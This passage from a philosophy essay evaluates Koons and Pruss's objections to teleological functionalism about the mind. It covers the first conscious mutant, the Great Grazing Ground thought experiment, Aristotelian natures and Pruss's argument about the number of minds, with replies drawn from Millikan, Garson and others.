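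But the mixed account has strange consequences for a mind that people build. Suppose a machine is running without trouble at 7 volts, and that it would be in pain if its normal supply were 5 volts but calm if its normal supply were 9. If the makers' intentions decide which voltage is normal, they could end its pain by changing their minds. Bigelow and Pargetter's version has a similar consequence, because it still depends on what people have in mind, though when they select the device rather than when they first design it. We can accept that people's plans determine what a can opener is for, but not that they determine whether something is in pain.

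### The first conscious mutant

Koons and Pruss's next argument concerns an animal they call Sim, a distant vertebrate ancestor of ours.

1. On an evolutionary version of functionalism, an animal is conscious only if its brain has structures that are supposed to play the right roles.
2. A structure is supposed to play a role only if playing it helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce.
3. Sim was the first animal with the neural structures responsible for consciousness, so they had not helped any of its ancestors.
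4. Therefore Sim was not conscious, though its children were.

They find this implausible in itself. They also say it makes consciousness useless, because Sim's children, with no relevant new mutations, would have behaved much as Sim did.

The problem remains even though evolution probably produced consciousness in more than one step, because any new structure has to appear before selection can favour it. If the last structure needed for consciousness appeared gradually, there might be no definite first conscious animal, but consciousness would still arrive later than the structures responsible for it.

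The charge that consciousness would be useless is less convincing. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery fold in the same way, though only the genuine one is money, because of its history. Similarly, the structures in Sim's children can cause their behaviour even if only history makes those structures conscious. The children's conscious states would then have many effects, though being *conscious* would add nothing to those effects. Mossio and colleagues make a related complaint about historical theories in general, that we learn nothing about how the present organism works from knowing a function.

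Millikan has a more radical reply to cases like this. She considers an exact double of a living person that forms by chance, and accepts that its heart has no proper function. She compares it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She offers a theory of what functions actually are, like the chemists' theory that water is H₂O, and says we shouldn't test such a theory by inventing cases. There has never been a double like this, so she doesn't think our reactions to one tell us much.

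This defence is much weaker for Sim. Chance doubles may never exist, but every inherited adaptation had to appear first in some animal. The comparison with fool's gold is also harder to accept for consciousness. If Sim's nerves and brain responded to a wound exactly as its children's did, we would need a strong reason to say that only the children were in pain.

The weaker use of purpose gives a better answer. Sim's new structures had no history, but its lungs, its blood and the rest of its brain did. Given that history, Sim's normal conditions are air, a healthy body and the absence of interference. A functionalist can then count Sim as conscious if its whole brain, including the new structures, would work in the right way in those conditions. This approach gives up Millikan's definition of what each structure is for but keeps her explanation of normal conditions.

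The proposal would not help with a mutation that works only in surroundings where none of the animal's ancestors lived. It also does not identify an environment for the woman who formed by chance, or for a mouse-like creature born to a fish. Under both Bigelow and Pargetter's theory and the self-maintenance account, Sim's structures can have functions from the start rather than only after one generation.

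### The Great Grazing Ground

Koons and Pruss have another argument, which they think rules out any account that relies on natural selection. It depends on what it means for a trait to contribute to survival. Suppose rabbits twitch a leg whenever a cosmic ray hits a certain point on the spinal cord, and one rabbit twitched while finding some carrots. The twitch was part of what happened, but it doesn't explain why the rabbit survived instead of dying. To avoid counting the twitch as an adaptation, an account must require that an adaptation help explain why some creatures survived or reproduced *and others didn't*.

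They then imagine the Great Grazing Ground, an endless region from which nothing can affect the rest of the world. In the first version, an organism on a planet like ours vanishes just before it dies and arrives in the Ground, where it dies. An exact copy of the corpse it would have left appears at home. In the second version, everything outside the Ground is the same, but aliens in the Ground rescue every new arrival and make it immortal and able to reproduce for ever.

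1. If two worlds differ only inside a region that cannot affect anything outside it, they contain the same minds outside that region.
2. The planet in the first version has minds, because its history of selection is essentially ours.
3. In the second version, every organism survives and goes on reproducing, so there is no natural selection.
4. If minds depend on natural selection, there are therefore no minds on the planet in the second version.
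5. By steps 1 and 2, there are minds on that planet, so minds do not depend on natural selection.

Step 3 is doubtful. Suppose that on the planet each sharp-eyed rabbit leaves three offspring before it vanishes, and each dull-eyed rabbit leaves one. If we start with equal numbers and ignore mating, sharp-eyed rabbits will outnumber dull-eyed ones 27 to 1 in the third generation of offspring. This happens in both versions. The aliens later give every rabbit endless descendants in the Ground, but that doesn't change the numbers on the planet or the reason for them. Selection requires only that some creatures leave more offspring than others because of their traits, as the sharp-eyed rabbits do on the planet.

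If Koons and Pruss insisted that we count descendants everywhere, Garson would have a reason to refuse. He defines a population as individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rabbits in the Ground can't affect the chances of rabbits on the planet, so they don't belong to the same population. Roloff criticises Garson's wider theory in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023), arguing that only things that are in some sense reproductions can have functions. This dispute doesn't affect the reply about the Ground, because rabbits do reproduce.

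Someone could also reject step 1, which assumes that minds don't depend on what happens in the Ground. Koons and Pruss say the aliens could then create or remove minds elsewhere without affecting anything there, which would be worse than magic. But facts can depend on distant events that have no local effect. A woman becomes a widow as soon as her husband dies, however far away he is. Becoming a widow need not change her experience, though, and most people would find it much harder to believe that her pain depended on a region that couldn't affect her. The reply to step 3 is therefore better, because it lets a functionalist accept step 1. That step is much weaker than Pruss's premise that having a mind is intrinsic.

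In his blog post, Pruss also suggests extending his original argument to evolution, though he doesn't say how. We might imagine an idle rescuer who would have saved any of our ancestors about to die for lack of some trait. If none of them lacked it, he had nothing to do, but there was also no selection between those with the trait and those without. If some lacked it and died, he didn't save them. So a rescuer who never acts can't undo selection that actually took place. Historical accounts have an important advantage here because they rely on actual births and deaths, which makes them less exposed to Frankfurt's kind of case.

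Neither reply helps with the world that began by chance five minutes ago, because that world contains no past births or deaths. This simple case is harder than the Grazing Ground for functionalists who rely on history.

Koons and Pruss also doubt that evolutionists can define reproduction without mentioning functions. Organisms that reproduce sexually never make exact copies of themselves, so we have to say which features an offspring must share with its parents. Koons and Pruss think these features are mostly functions. An evolutionist can answer that biologists can trace the copying of genes by their chemical sequence before they know what a gene is for.

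### Powers that belong to a thing's nature

Koons and Pruss conclude that functionalists should go back to Aristotle. On their account, a thing is supposed to produce an effect on a certain kind of occasion if and only if its nature includes a power to do so. The power is directed at its exercise, even if it is never exercised. A woman wearing a bomb keeps the power to go from S to S′, because the bomb doesn't change her nature. On this view, we can say what powers she has without first choosing an environment, and the appropriate environment is one in which she could exercise them.

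The Aristotelian account handles the bystander cases directly and keeps minds intrinsic. But it gives us no way to discover what is in a thing's nature. To learn which powers human brains have, we would study healthy people in ordinary surroundings, as Boorse or Millikan would. Aristotelians can say that these people reveal the powers, but we still need a reason to choose them rather than others. On this account, some surroundings are right for a human brain, but we have to identify them in other ways.

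Koons and Pruss could reply that explanation has to stop somewhere, as it does with an electron's most basic powers. That is reasonable for an electron, but a brain consists of parts whose powers we know something about, and we would expect those parts and their arrangement to explain what the brain can do. Koons and Pruss accept that their theory conflicts with this expectation. They call the theory non-reductive and non-physicalist because it doesn't allow mental states to consist merely in the physical states of particles.

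Between pulses, the contents of Edna's and Paula's heads are exactly alike, but an Aristotelian would presumably say that a neuron in one head has the power of an AND gate and the matching neuron in the other has that of an OR gate. If powers are intrinsic, the two women must have different natures that no examination of their atoms would reveal. Sim might have its parents' nature, in which case its new structures are defects, or a new nature that includes consciousness. The woman who formed by chance might have human nature or none. The theory is compatible with any of these answers and gives us no way to choose between them.

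Built things raise a further problem, which Pruss discusses in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* (2004). He imagines a mind made of simple components, with an exact copy of it far away. He then treats each component and its copy as one larger component. A pair is in a given state when both members are in that state, and it counts as broken if they differ. Since they never differ, the pairs have the same functional organisation as the original and go through the same states. Standard functionalism therefore implies that there are three minds, but copying one mind should give only two.

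A functionalist might say that the pairs don't form a real system, because nothing would happen if the members of a pair differed. Pruss therefore adds a man called Black, who would blow up both minds if they ever diverged. They never diverge, so he does nothing. If his presence turns the pairs into a real system, an idle watcher has created a mind just by having a plan. This reverses the argument about the watched gate, where an idle watcher seemed to remove a function.

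Pruss says an Aristotelian functionalist can avoid the extra mind by requiring each component to have a single, unified nature, which a scattered pair may lack. But this requirement causes a problem if a mind can consist of matter. Suppose we replace the parts of someone's brain one at a time with electronic parts that do the same jobs. It seems she would stay conscious throughout. But if artefacts have no unified natures, none of her new parts would count as a component of a mind. In 2004 Pruss said he did not endorse Aristotelian functionalism. In their later chapter, he and Koons argue that an Aristotelian theory is the only defensible naturalist theory of mind, but they do not discuss this replacement problem.

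### Purpose and the aims of functionalism

Pruss says that purpose "is not what functionalism wants". This is true of Aristotelian purpose if the aim is to explain minds in physical and causal terms, but it isn't obviously true of purpose that comes from natural selection. By "teleological", Garson means only that stating a trait's function often explains why the trait exists by pointing to one of its useful effects. For example, biologists may say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This explanation involves zebras, flies and past reproduction, but no goal that nature is pursuing. An environment can therefore be objectively appropriate without purposes of Aristotle's kind, and the second half of Pruss's dilemma does not hold as he states it.

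A functionalist who accepts this can still hold that minds may be made of different materials, so that a Martian's silicon state is a pain if it has the right role and history. She can also still describe the mind by a table of states, inputs and outputs, using history to decide which surroundings the table assumes. But in his 2004 paper, Pruss describes functionalism as the view that anything with the same functional organisation as a mind is itself a mind. If that organisation is just a pattern of states and responses, a historical theory has to reject this view, because a chance duplicate could have the pattern without the history.

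Pruss observes that the Aristotelian version, unlike standard functionalism, does not obviously imply that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, since the computer may lack the required nature. A theory of self-maintenance could keep more of the original principle for living things, because duplicates in the same surroundings maintain themselves in the same way. But it would not yet identify the appropriate surroundings for a computer, which neither grows nor repairs its own parts.
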